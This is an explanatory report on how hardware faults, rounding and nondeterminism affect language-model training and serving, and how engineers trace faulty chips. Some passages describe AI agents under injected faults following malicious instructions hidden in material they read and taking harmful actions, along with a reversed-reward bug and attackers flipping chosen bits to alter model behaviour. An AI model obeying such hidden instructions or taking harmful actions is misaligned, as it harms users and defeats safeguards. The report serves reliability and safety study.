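The models in these studies are small by current standards. The largest pretraining run used a model with about 8 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 3 405B, and covered only the beginning of training. The studies also differ in how they measured normal variation, which determines whether they can distinguish a fault's effect from chance.

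| Study | Largest model trained from scratch | Source of faults | Measure of normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 15 defective nodes | One new seed, in fine-tuning only |
| Pei and colleagues | About 5 billion | 12 defective machines | None reported |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Flipped bits | Ten seeds, for the loss |
| Xia and colleagues | About 1 billion | Flipped bits | Repeated fault-free runs, for the loss |
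| Tyagi and colleagues | 355 million | Simulated H100 defects | Repeated fault-free runs, for perplexity |

Frequent faults can raise the final loss by more than a new random seed would change it. In the longer runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults in about one step out of 100 raised the final loss by more than ten times the variation between seeds, although the researchers measured that variation in shorter runs of the smallest model. At the much lower rates that companies report for whole training jobs, no published experiment has found a lasting effect on the loss larger than that of a new seed.

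The experiments on real hardware also exaggerate the effect of a single bad machine because the faulty node did all the computation. In a large job, it would contribute to only one of many copies of the model, and averaging gradients across the copies would considerably shrink an error of 5.1%. This should make dangerous spikes less likely, but it might not prevent drift, since a change in the last bit of one weight can be enough to start it. The experiments also used 15 nodes that the provider's tests had caught, and faulty nodes that pass those tests and stay in service probably make errors less often.

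Other differences could make a real job more vulnerable. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pretraining, but they warn that their runs may have been too short or their model too small to show any. A rare error has far more chances to occur at a bad moment in a training job that lasts months, and wider models may trigger faults that smaller ones do not.

All these studies judged the finished models by their loss, perplexity, agreement with a healthy model or accuracy on standard tests. None examined whether faults had changed other behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses. Accuracy scores could easily fail to reveal such a change, just as they did not reveal that 35% of MathQA answers had changed on Node 5.

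## Could a fault push a model's behaviour in a particular direction?

Changing the random seed alters many of a model's answers, but it doesn't usually make the model less honest or more willing to help with a crime. For a hardware fault to do that, it would have to push the weights in the same direction many times, or make a single change that happened to have a large effect.

### Random errors partly cancel, but biased errors add up

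Suppose a fault adds an error to one weight at every training step. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their variances add up to Tσ² after T steps, so the weight typically moves by σ√T. If the fault instead adds the same amount b at every step, the weight moves by bT.

| Steps | Random errors of size 1 | Constant error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
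| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The constant error is a hundred times smaller, yet it catches up after 10,000 steps.

This arithmetic leaves out how training corrects errors. If an error makes the model's predictions worse, later gradients push the weight back. If they undo 1% of the displacement at each step, the constant error of 0.01 never moves the weight by more than 1, because at that distance the correction cancels the error. A bias can build up freely only where the training data hardly constrain the model, which may include behaviour that few training examples test.

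Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a training failure on healthy hardware to biased rounding errors. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with FlashAttention in bfloat16, the loss exploded after several thousand steps. Rounding errors normally cancel, but in one attention layer they tended to have the same sign and pushed the weights in similar directions at different steps. A small change to the calculation reduced the bias and made training stable. The accumulated error had made training fail, which engineers notice, rather than teaching the model a new behaviour.

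Random errors can be much larger without such an effect. Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of a normal run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

A defective chip can produce either kind of error. For example, a fraction bit stuck at 0 can only move numbers towards zero. This bias lowers positive numbers and raises negative ones, so if both are equally common, the errors largely cancel when the program adds the numbers up.

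### Wrong words and wrong experts

Most numbers inside a model have no simple meaning, but some numbers a training program handles stand for something specific, such as a word. Two of ByteDance's cases involved such numbers, and both ended in a crash.

The miscalculated remainder affected token numbers, each of which selects a row in a table that holds a vector for every token. The program divides the token number by the vocabulary size and keeps the remainder, so the result should always be a valid row number. The faulty GPU returned a row number outside the table, and the lookup failed.

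If the wrong number had been within the table's range, the program would have continued with a different token's vector, and the backward pass would have adjusted that vector instead of the correct one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and token numbers stored in 64 bits, flipping one random bit would give another valid token about a quarter of the time.

Occasional random word substitutions would resemble typos, which are already common in training text. A GPU that always replaced one word with another would be more worrying, because it would teach the model a false association. But in a job with 1,000 copies of the model, the faulty GPU would affect only about one in 1,000 occurrences of that word, and the other copies would still learn the correct association.

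The second case involved a mixture-of-experts model. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with four tokens and two experts, each of which should receive two tokens. The program counts the tokens for each expert and separately fills in a table with a 1 to mark each token's expert. The faulty GPU filled in this table incorrectly. The program then crashed when it tried to divide the selected tokens according to the counts, because the sizes did not match.

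In the published code, the final step fails only if the total number of selected tokens is wrong. If the GPU had put a 1 in the wrong column, the total would still have been four and the program would have continued. One expert would then have processed and learned from a token meant for the other.

The harm from such an error could depend on which expert the token failed to reach. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of experts that are critical to the forward pass. A fault that repeatedly sent tokens away from one of them could make the model worse in general, but there is no particular reason to expect a specific change in its behaviour.

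### A software bug that reversed the reward

A software bug at OpenAI shows what a consistent error in a meaningful number can do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). The bug affected a task in which the model was supposed to continue a piece of text with positive sentiment, and the rewards reflected human ratings.

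Training also included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's natural language. If r is the reward, K measures that distance and β sets the strength of the penalty, the model should maximize

r − βK.

Reversing the sign of this whole expression gives −r + βK, which favours low ratings and unnatural text. The result would usually be gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which is consistent with the model maximizing

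−(r + βK) = −r − βK.

Training therefore pushed the model towards text that would get the lowest ratings, while keeping it fluent. Because the human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run that was going wrong.

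### Why a chip is unlikely to do the same

A bug in shared code affects every machine that runs it in the same way each time, whereas a defective chip is usually one among many, and its errors depend on the data and operating conditions. When ByteDance's engineers ran one affected job ten times from the same checkpoint, the loss spiked in at least six runs, though not always at the same step. The same circuits in a chip also process many different quantities during a training step, so a fault is unlikely to affect only the reward.

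Faulty hardware sometimes repeats a specific error. One processor core at Meta, for example, repeatedly computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0. But for a hardware fault to have the same effect as OpenAI's bug, it would have to reverse most of the rewards in a job while leaving the rest of the training intact.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how many wrong rewards it takes to reverse learning. They considered training in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. If the checker accepts a fraction FP of wrong answers and rejects a fraction FN of correct ones, the direction of learning depends on

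J = 1 − FP − FN.

The model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. The researchers confirmed this pattern by training a model with 3 billion weights to write Python code.

Suppose 16 GPUs each compute an equal share of the rewards, and one of them reverses every reward it computes. FP and FN are then both 1/16, so J is 0.875 and the model still learns in the right direction. If mistakes are equally common for right and wrong answers, more than half of the rewards must be wrong before learning reverses. A single chip could cause that only if it computed more than half of the rewards.

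Wrong rewards can still do damage below that threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one experiment, a Qwen model scored 75.9% on a maths test after training with correct rewards, and 72.0% after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions. But a Llama model's training collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

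### Reinforcement learning and small jobs

A single number, the reward, determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to repeat an entire answer, so flipping its sign can reverse what the model learns from hundreds of tokens. By contrast, flipping the sign bit of a number in matrix multiplications had no noticeable effect on the loss in experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues.

Some reward errors cancel out, however. A common method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

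advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. A chip that adds 5 to every reward, or multiplies every reward by 100, leaves these advantages unchanged. An error in a single reward can do more harm. If the last reward becomes 1,000, the first answer, which is correct, gets almost the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones.

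Wrong rewards can teach a model a specific behaviour only if they depend on what it writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this using arithmetic problems and a checker designed to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with invented results. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked correctly. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. But when a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

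That last result suggests that an intermittent hardware fault would be unlikely to teach a model a particular behaviour. A faulty chip running a reward model, a network that scores answers, could in principle give certain wording higher scores, because different text produces different numbers inside the chip. The model being trained would learn to favour that wording only if the error were frequent and consistent enough, and if the model already produced the wording sometimes.

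Small training jobs are more exposed to hardware errors because averaging gradients over fewer model copies dilutes an error less. Developers often use fine-tuning jobs much smaller than pretraining to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a fault there could matter more for safety.

A fault near the end of a job also leaves little time for recovery, as in the fine-tuning run by Ma and colleagues that ended with zero accuracy. But many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. In Qiu and Yao's schedule, it fell to a hundredth of its peak, so the same update would move the weights only a hundredth as far. A lower learning rate doesn't protect against a fault that directly overwrites a weight after the last update.

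### A few critical weights

A fault might also matter because it hits an unusually important weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five broke down. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, the researchers zeroed weights chosen only for their large size, and this had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a critical weight.

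A random fault is unlikely to hit one of the weights that produce a model's largest activation spikes. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest spikes on each of 1,000 text samples. The model has 1.28 billion weights, so a fault that corrupted a single weight at random would have about a one in 142 million chance of hitting any of the nine. If it did, it would probably break the model, and developers would notice.

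Enough random bit flips can break a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which about three in every 10,000 weight bits flipped. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials and stayed near normal in most of the others. Flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce some of the failures.

An attacker can change a model's behaviour in a chosen way by flipping specific bits. This is weak evidence about random faults, because the attacker searches for the few bits that have the desired effect. A model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16 has 128 billion bits, and a random fault can hit any of them, whatever their effect on behaviour.

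### Tests of safety-relevant behaviour

No published experiment appears to have introduced random hardware faults during training and then tested whether the model refused harmful requests, answered honestly or behaved safely in other ways. Most studies of faults in finished models don't test for these behaviours either. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language models measured how often faults caused errors or changed outputs, but not what fraction of the changes was harmful.

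The closest evidence comes from faults in models that had already been trained. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested three models, each with about 30 billion weights, as agents that used software tools to complete tasks over several steps. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the error in place until the run ended.

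One test put the models in situations where they could take a harmful action. With faults, the share of runs with harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite4.1-30B. The percentages are consistent with about 54 fault-free runs and 90 faulty runs per model. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen3.6 difference would run from about −7 to +25 percentage points, so the rise may be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation.

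Another test measured how often an agent followed malicious instructions hidden in material it read. On average, faults changed the success rate of these attacks by at most 1.6 percentage points. But the researchers also selected one random fault that had caused a failure and reran the whole test on Qwen3.6-27B with that fault in place. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the model completed its ordinary tasks about as well as before. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 92%.

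This is the strongest sign so far that a random fault can weaken a particular safeguard without visibly breaking the model. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose the fault for its effect. The result applies most directly to a fault that corrupts a finished model's weights, for instance while the program saves the final checkpoint. If a fault occurs earlier in training, later updates could reverse or amplify the change.

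Faults can also make a model produce false statements without specifically affecting its honesty. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of finished models and gave them maths and programming problems. At low error rates, the wrong answers were mostly fluent but contained contradictions or flawed reasoning. At high rates, the models produced meaningless strings of tokens. The experiment measured whether models could still solve problems, so it can't show whether faults made them more willing to deceive.

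## Would training be reproducible if the hardware never failed?

Two healthy machines can train the same model with the same code, data and seed and end up with different weights. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In training software, that order often varies by chance or with the layout of the cluster. Engineers who want a run to repeat exactly have to keep the order of additions the same throughout the program.

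### Why the order of addition matters

In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so the format cannot store 257. When a program adds 1 to 256, the exact answer lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rounding rule picks 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Formats with more bits produce smaller errors of the same kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes shuffling eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them after each shuffle. The exact sum was always 0, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of zero.

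A GPU splits a long sum among many processing blocks and then combines their partial sums. One fast method is atomic addition, in which each block adds its partial sum to a common total as soon as it finishes. Every partial sum is counted, but the order of the additions depends on which blocks finish first, and that can change from run to run.

Most operations in a language model don't need atomic addition, so a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times normally returns the same bits every time. In training, differences between runs arise mainly in the backward pass. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies the attention gradients as one source and mixture-of-experts layers, where several GPUs write to the same block of memory at once, as another.

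Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, measured the effect for attention on healthy GPUs. They ran the same backward pass ten times on the same inputs and recorded the largest change in any gradient. This change averaged 4.9 × 10^−4 for the type of attention that language models use.

The order of addition can also depend on which kernel runs. GPU libraries often contain several kernels for the same multiplication, and training software may time them and keep the fastest, so a slight difference in timing can change which one it keeps. The choice can also depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's library selected different kernels on three types of NVIDIA GPU, so the same model computed slightly different scores for the next token on each.

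### Network layout and the number of GPUs

Averaging the gradients across a cluster requires another long sum. The communication software selects a method for combining the numbers based on the network, such as passing them around a ring or up a tree. If a network card fails or a link slows down, the software may switch methods and change the order of addition.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on five network layouts at ByteDance. Over about 100 steps, the losses differed by up to roughly 0.01, although no GPU was faulty.

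Going from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. The plotted differences between the two GPU counts are on the order of 1, about a hundred times those between network layouts.

Rounding alone probably can't explain so large a gap within 100 steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that the training software divides the model and merges operations differently at different scales. The order of the data may also have changed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues note in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that conventional data loaders produce different batches when the number of workers changes, so two runs may measure their loss on different text at the same step. The ByteDance experiment doesn't separate these causes.

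An engineer who suspects a bad GPU might rerun the job on a smaller cluster and compare the losses, but this could make healthy hardware look defective.

### How small differences grow

A rounding difference in one gradient can become much larger at the next weight update. On its first step, AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the gradient. Suppose a gradient is 10^−6 in one run, and rounding makes it −10^−6 in another. The weight moves in opposite directions in the two runs, so its two values differ by about twice the learning rate. Later steps widen the gap, as they did after errors on the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues tested.

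How far the runs separate depends on when the difference appears. In the experiments where Kwok and colleagues changed one copy of a network and trained both copies identically, sensitivity to the change dropped sharply within the first 0.5% of training, well before warm-up ended. Halfway through training, the change had to be about a tenth the size of the network's initial random weights to leave a loss barrier between the final networks.

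The researchers also tested whether the two networks were the same except for the order of their neurons. Rearranging the neurons to match as closely as possible did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

A longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all reduced the sensitivity, but no tested combination removed it. Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, increased it. The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple model of chaos, and the cause of its growth rate is still unknown.

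*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar early period of sensitivity, when a perturbation of size 10^−7 was enough to change later predictions.

Ordinary training software introduces rounding differences from the first step, so they are present throughout the sensitive period. But most of the detailed measurements come from small image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues studied language models only during fine-tuning, where earlier and larger changes also had more effect.

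### Variation in behaviour

Differences between runs with different seeds give a rough idea of how much the behaviour of same-seed runs could vary when they drift apart like this. In pretraining, the variation between seeds is usually modest. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Training progressed very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

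Fine-tuning results vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks. On the least stable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22).

Safety-related behaviour can also vary. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds and scored how harmful its answers were. The most extreme case was a Llama model with about a billion weights, which scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which measures of bias changed with the pretraining seed.

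A range of nine points is about as large as the rise in harmful actions that Rubey and colleagues saw when they injected faults into Qwen3.6-27B. The two studies used different tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, to blame a change of that size on hardware, researchers would first need results from several fault-free runs with different seeds.

### What bitwise determinism requires

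Bitwise determinism means that the same inputs always give exactly the same bits. Training can still use random choices, as long as the program regenerates the same ones from the same checkpoint. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its GPUs, treats a fixed seed and bitwise determinism as separate goals and says the first adds little overhead.

ByteDance's engineers enforce determinism in several parts of the training system:

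- **Kernels:** They turn off automatic selection, so that the same operation always runs the same code.
- **Sums within a GPU:** They make atomic additions happen in a set order, and rewrite kernels whose results could still depend on timing.
- **Communication:** They fix the method for combining gradients and the number of channels, even if the network changes.
- **Experts:** In mixture-of-experts models, they fix the order in which tokens go to the experts.

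These rules apply during normal training as well as in later replays. If engineers switched them on only after a problem, the replay would use different kernels from the run they wanted to investigate.

DeepSeek avoided some of the waiting that a fixed order can cause. For attention gradients, each processing block writes to its own area of memory, and a later step adds up the stored values in a fixed order. The blocks can therefore finish in any order without affecting the result.

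A deterministic program may still give different bits on a different type of chip. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn took on the harder goal of identical results across ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Even a × b + c can give different results, because some hardware rounds only at the end and some also rounds after the multiplication. Their software always rounds twice.

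Apple GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while the other chips keep them by default, so the software sets them to zero everywhere. Each platform's random number generator turns the same seed into a different sequence, so the software instead calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the dataset, so it stays the same if the number of GPUs changes.

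### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance report that step times with and without determinism differ by less than 0.01%, and that debugging takes 70% less time with it. Engineers can replay a few steps to find out whether the data, the model, the software or a chip caused a problem. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure.

Qiang and colleagues, some of whom also work at ByteDance, found a much larger slowdown in one operation. Deterministic mode cut the speed of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9%, because processing blocks had to wait their turn to add to the total. If that operation took 10% of a training step, a slowdown of that size would lengthen the whole step by about 6%.

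Much of the waiting is avoidable. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast by changing the order in which blocks do their work. A complete model layer, including the forward pass, ran about 5% faster on average, which they say matches their experience on thousands of GPUs.

That gain is hard to reconcile with an overhead below 0.01%, unless the lower figure already includes improved kernels or attention takes a small share of the time in the jobs measured. Zheng and colleagues wrote some deterministic kernels themselves, but they don't break down the overhead. A company with specialized engineers can achieve their figure, but someone who simply turns on the deterministic mode in standard software may see a higher overhead.

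Making results identical across different hardware slows training far more. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 GPUs. Their software processed about 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for an optimized version in PyTorch, the standard training framework. During the actual run, the software also computed a fingerprint of the training state after every step so that others could check it. This reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, about 6.7 times slower than the PyTorch version.

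| Source | What is deterministic | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ByteDance's production training | Less than 0.01% of step time |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and serving | "Minimal", with no overall figure |
| Qiang and colleagues | Attention backward pass only | Up to 37.9% lower speed before improvements |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training, with the same bits on different hardware | About 5 times slower on 48 GPUs, or 12 times slower for bfloat16 on eight |

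Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit integers because their bfloat16 version was about 1.6 times slower. After 400 billion tokens, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a bfloat16 run in PyTorch. Repeated faults raised the loss by about 0.1 in the longer experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues. Using 8-bit integers to make reproducible training faster may therefore have affected the loss of Donaghy and colleagues' model more than a badly defective chip would have.

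### Why a finished model can give different answers

Serving a finished model (running it to answer users' requests) has a different reproducibility problem. It involves only the forward pass, which normally contains no atomic additions, so a server that receives exactly the same group of requests twice normally returns the same answers.

A user's request, however, shares a batch with other people's requests, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software may use different kernels for small and large batches, or split the sums differently. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how many other people are using the server.

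Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the most likely next token, so every answer should have been identical, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

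All 1,000 answers were the same with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the normal server, 55 seconds with the first version of these kernels and 42 seconds after one improvement. *Detent* (2026) reports that the existing batch-independent modes of two popular serving programs took between 1.6 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Its approach keeps most of the fast kernels but makes the choice between them independent of the batch.

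Batch-independent kernels don't guarantee the same output on different chips. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared the same model's responses to identical requests on two types of NVIDIA GPU. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but each configuration's accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and the nine main conclusions that were rechecked stayed the same.

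Serving also affects training when developers use reinforcement learning. Typically, a serving program generates the answers, and a separate training program calculates how likely the model was to write them. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from text that a slightly different model produced. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected. Training went smoothly when they corrected for it mathematically or made the two programs agree bit for bit. To repeat a reinforcement learning run exactly, developers therefore need deterministic serving as well as deterministic training.

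### What a hardware fault adds

Even on hardware that never fails, a training run can be repeated exactly only if its computation is deterministic. Healthy chips of the same type should then produce the same bits, so an unexplained mismatch points to a fault, and engineers use this to find defective chips. Without determinism, a small hardware error is hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

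But determinism can't make an intermittent fault repeat, because the training program doesn't control the conditions that trigger it. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT 50 times on a defective GPU, and the loss diverged only once. Recreating that run on the same GPU would require the fault to occur in the same calculation and produce the same wrong number, with no other errors from the chip.

An exact replay becomes less likely as errors accumulate. If a run contains ten errors, and each has a 50% chance of recurring in exactly the same form, all ten would recur in only about one replay in a thousand. A permanent fault that always gives the same wrong answer to the same calculation could recur on the original chip, but not on a healthy replacement.

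Replaying a corrupted training job on healthy hardware recreates the run that would have happened without the fault. The weights that the corrupted run produced can't be reliably recovered from the code, data and seed, so they exist only in saved checkpoints. If a replay doesn't match a checkpoint, an auditor has to work out whether a fault caused the difference.

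## How is a hardware fault told apart from an ordinary loss spike and traced to a chip?

A defective chip can cause a loss spike, but so can unusual training text, a learning rate that is too high, or numbers that grow too large. According to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*, the usual first test is to go back to a checkpoint and repeat the calculation to see whether the strange behaviour returns. To interpret the result, engineers need to know what a repeat on healthy hardware would look like.

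### Ordinary causes of loss spikes

A learning rate can work for thousands of steps and then become too high. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is hw, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight from w to

(1 − ηh)w.

With η = 0.01 and h = 150, the factor is −0.5. The weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it than before. If training moves the model into a sharper region where h = 250, the factor becomes −1.5. Each step then takes the weight further from the minimum and more than doubles the loss. AdamW uses a more complicated update, but it can become unstable in a similar way when its steps are too large for the local curvature.

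A batch of odd text, such as a long run of repeated characters, can also cause a loss spike because it may produce gradients much larger than usual. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights whose gradients had been tiny can all move several times as far as normal in the same step.

Numerical problems can develop slowly. Attention scores may grow until softmax gives one token nearly all the probability, or rounding errors may build up in one direction, as they did in the failure that Qiu and Yao traced.

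### Restarting past a spike

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, reports about 20 loss spikes at irregular intervals, despite gradient clipping. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no spike, so the researchers concluded that a spike required a particular combination of data and weights, not just bad data.

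Meta trained OPT-175B at about the same time on 992 GPUs. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

These remedies get training going again but can leave the cause unknown. If a spike disappears after engineers skip some data, the data may have contributed to it, or an intermittent hardware fault may not have recurred. Engineers can tell which only by repeating the same batches before skipping them.

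Some later developers report much smoother training. DeepSeek had no irrecoverable loss spikes and made no rollbacks while training DeepSeek-V3 (2024). Moonshot AI reported no spikes at all for Kimi K2 (2025), which it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens while limiting attention scores. However, Wan and colleagues at ByteDance still list skipping problematic batches and adjusting settings among the reasons for changing a job's code partway through training.

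Harmless anomalies are also common. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who estimated that when the model's training looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in much the same way in the first two runs, as it would if the code or data had a repeatable problem. Runs 3 and 4 were normal. The loss spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different steps from before. The engineers stopped the job, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

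If the software is deterministic and every chip is sound, repeated runs from the same checkpoint with the same data will produce exactly the same bits, so either all of them spike at the same step or none do. A bad batch always arrives at the same step, and an excessive learning rate always has the same effect on the same weights. A spike that moves or disappears between runs must therefore have another cause.

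If training is not deterministic, the same pattern is much weaker evidence. Each run rounds its sums slightly differently, and if the model is close to instability, those differences could determine whether and when the loss spikes. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether this job was deterministic. The moving spikes gave the engineers good reason to suspect a chip, but the offline test is stronger evidence.

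A loss spike that returns at the same step when the run is repeated may still come from a hardware fault, because a chip with a permanent fault may produce the same wrong result every time it does the same calculation. Engineers therefore also need to repeat the work on other machines.

| Result of repeating the same steps | With deterministic settings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| The spike returns at the same step | Data, training settings, a repeatable bug, or a chip that always makes the same error | The same causes |
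| The spike moves or disappears | A faulty chip, or a timing bug that the settings do not control | The same causes, or ordinary rounding differences |
| The problem appears only when one particular machine takes part | A faulty machine | Probably a faulty machine, if the pattern holds over many repeats |

### Running one job on every machine

The AI company Adept used such repeats to find a bad machine. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a training run that produced a NaN. The engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the NaN appeared at a different step. This was suspicious but not conclusive, because their training was not deterministic.

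They then switched to deterministic training. The NaN still appeared at different points in different runs, although the loss values matched exactly until then. In one run, the loss began to differ slightly from all the earlier runs but never became NaN. The engineers realized that the same kind of error could have affected previous training runs without anyone noticing. The machines' ECC counters showed nothing unusual.

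To find the source, Adept ran the deterministic job separately on every machine, and within 1,000 seconds one machine gave a different result. After the engineers replaced that machine, the main job ran for weeks without a NaN.

In Adept's experience, a bad machine usually produces a detectable error within 1,000 seconds and almost never takes more than 10,000. That estimate can include only faults that eventually appeared, so it probably understates how long the rarest ones take to appear.

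Elsen and colleagues also traced an error to communication between machines. They regularly compared checksums of the weights and optimizer state, which should have been identical on every machine. Once, a third of the machines had one value and the rest had another. Separate errors on that many machines would almost never produce the same wrong checksum.

The way the machines shared their gradients explained this. In a common method, they first add up the gradients and then pass the finished sums around a ring. If a number changes while one machine is sending it to the next, every later machine receives the wrong number, but the earlier ones keep the correct one. ByteDance observed no such errors, so they may be uncommon or depend on the hardware.

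### Software bugs that look like faulty chips

Results can also change between runs because of a race condition, a software bug whose effect depends on which of two parallel tasks finishes first. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a ByteDance job that trained a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. A gradient-norm alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. When engineers reran the job, the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers, as they might with an intermittent hardware fault.

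The engineers spent five days switching settings and replacing kernels without finding the cause, which was a bug that had been in PyTorch for seven years. Parallel tasks computing gradients for the table of token vectors could corrupt a few rows if the text contained certain rare patterns of tokens. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

OpGuard finds such errors by recording a short fingerprint of the numbers at each operation in two runs and looking for the first mismatch. Engineers estimated that this would have cut the five-day search to 15 minutes.

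Zhou and colleagues list 11 difficult cases with reliable records of the time spent. Ten were caused by software or its configuration. The other was a hardware fault in which one wrong bit sent a token to the wrong expert, and the visible error appeared about 30 operations later. Finding it by hand took 14 days, the longest of the 11 searches. Engineers built OpGuard mainly to debug software, so the list probably understates the share of hardware faults, but it still suggests that engineers are often right to check the code first.

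A tool designed to find bad chips can also react to a software bug. Lei and colleagues report a case in which the training software read invalid input and a kernel then wrote data outside its assigned memory. Two computations of the same result no longer matched, so AEGIS raised the same alarm as it would for a faulty GPU.

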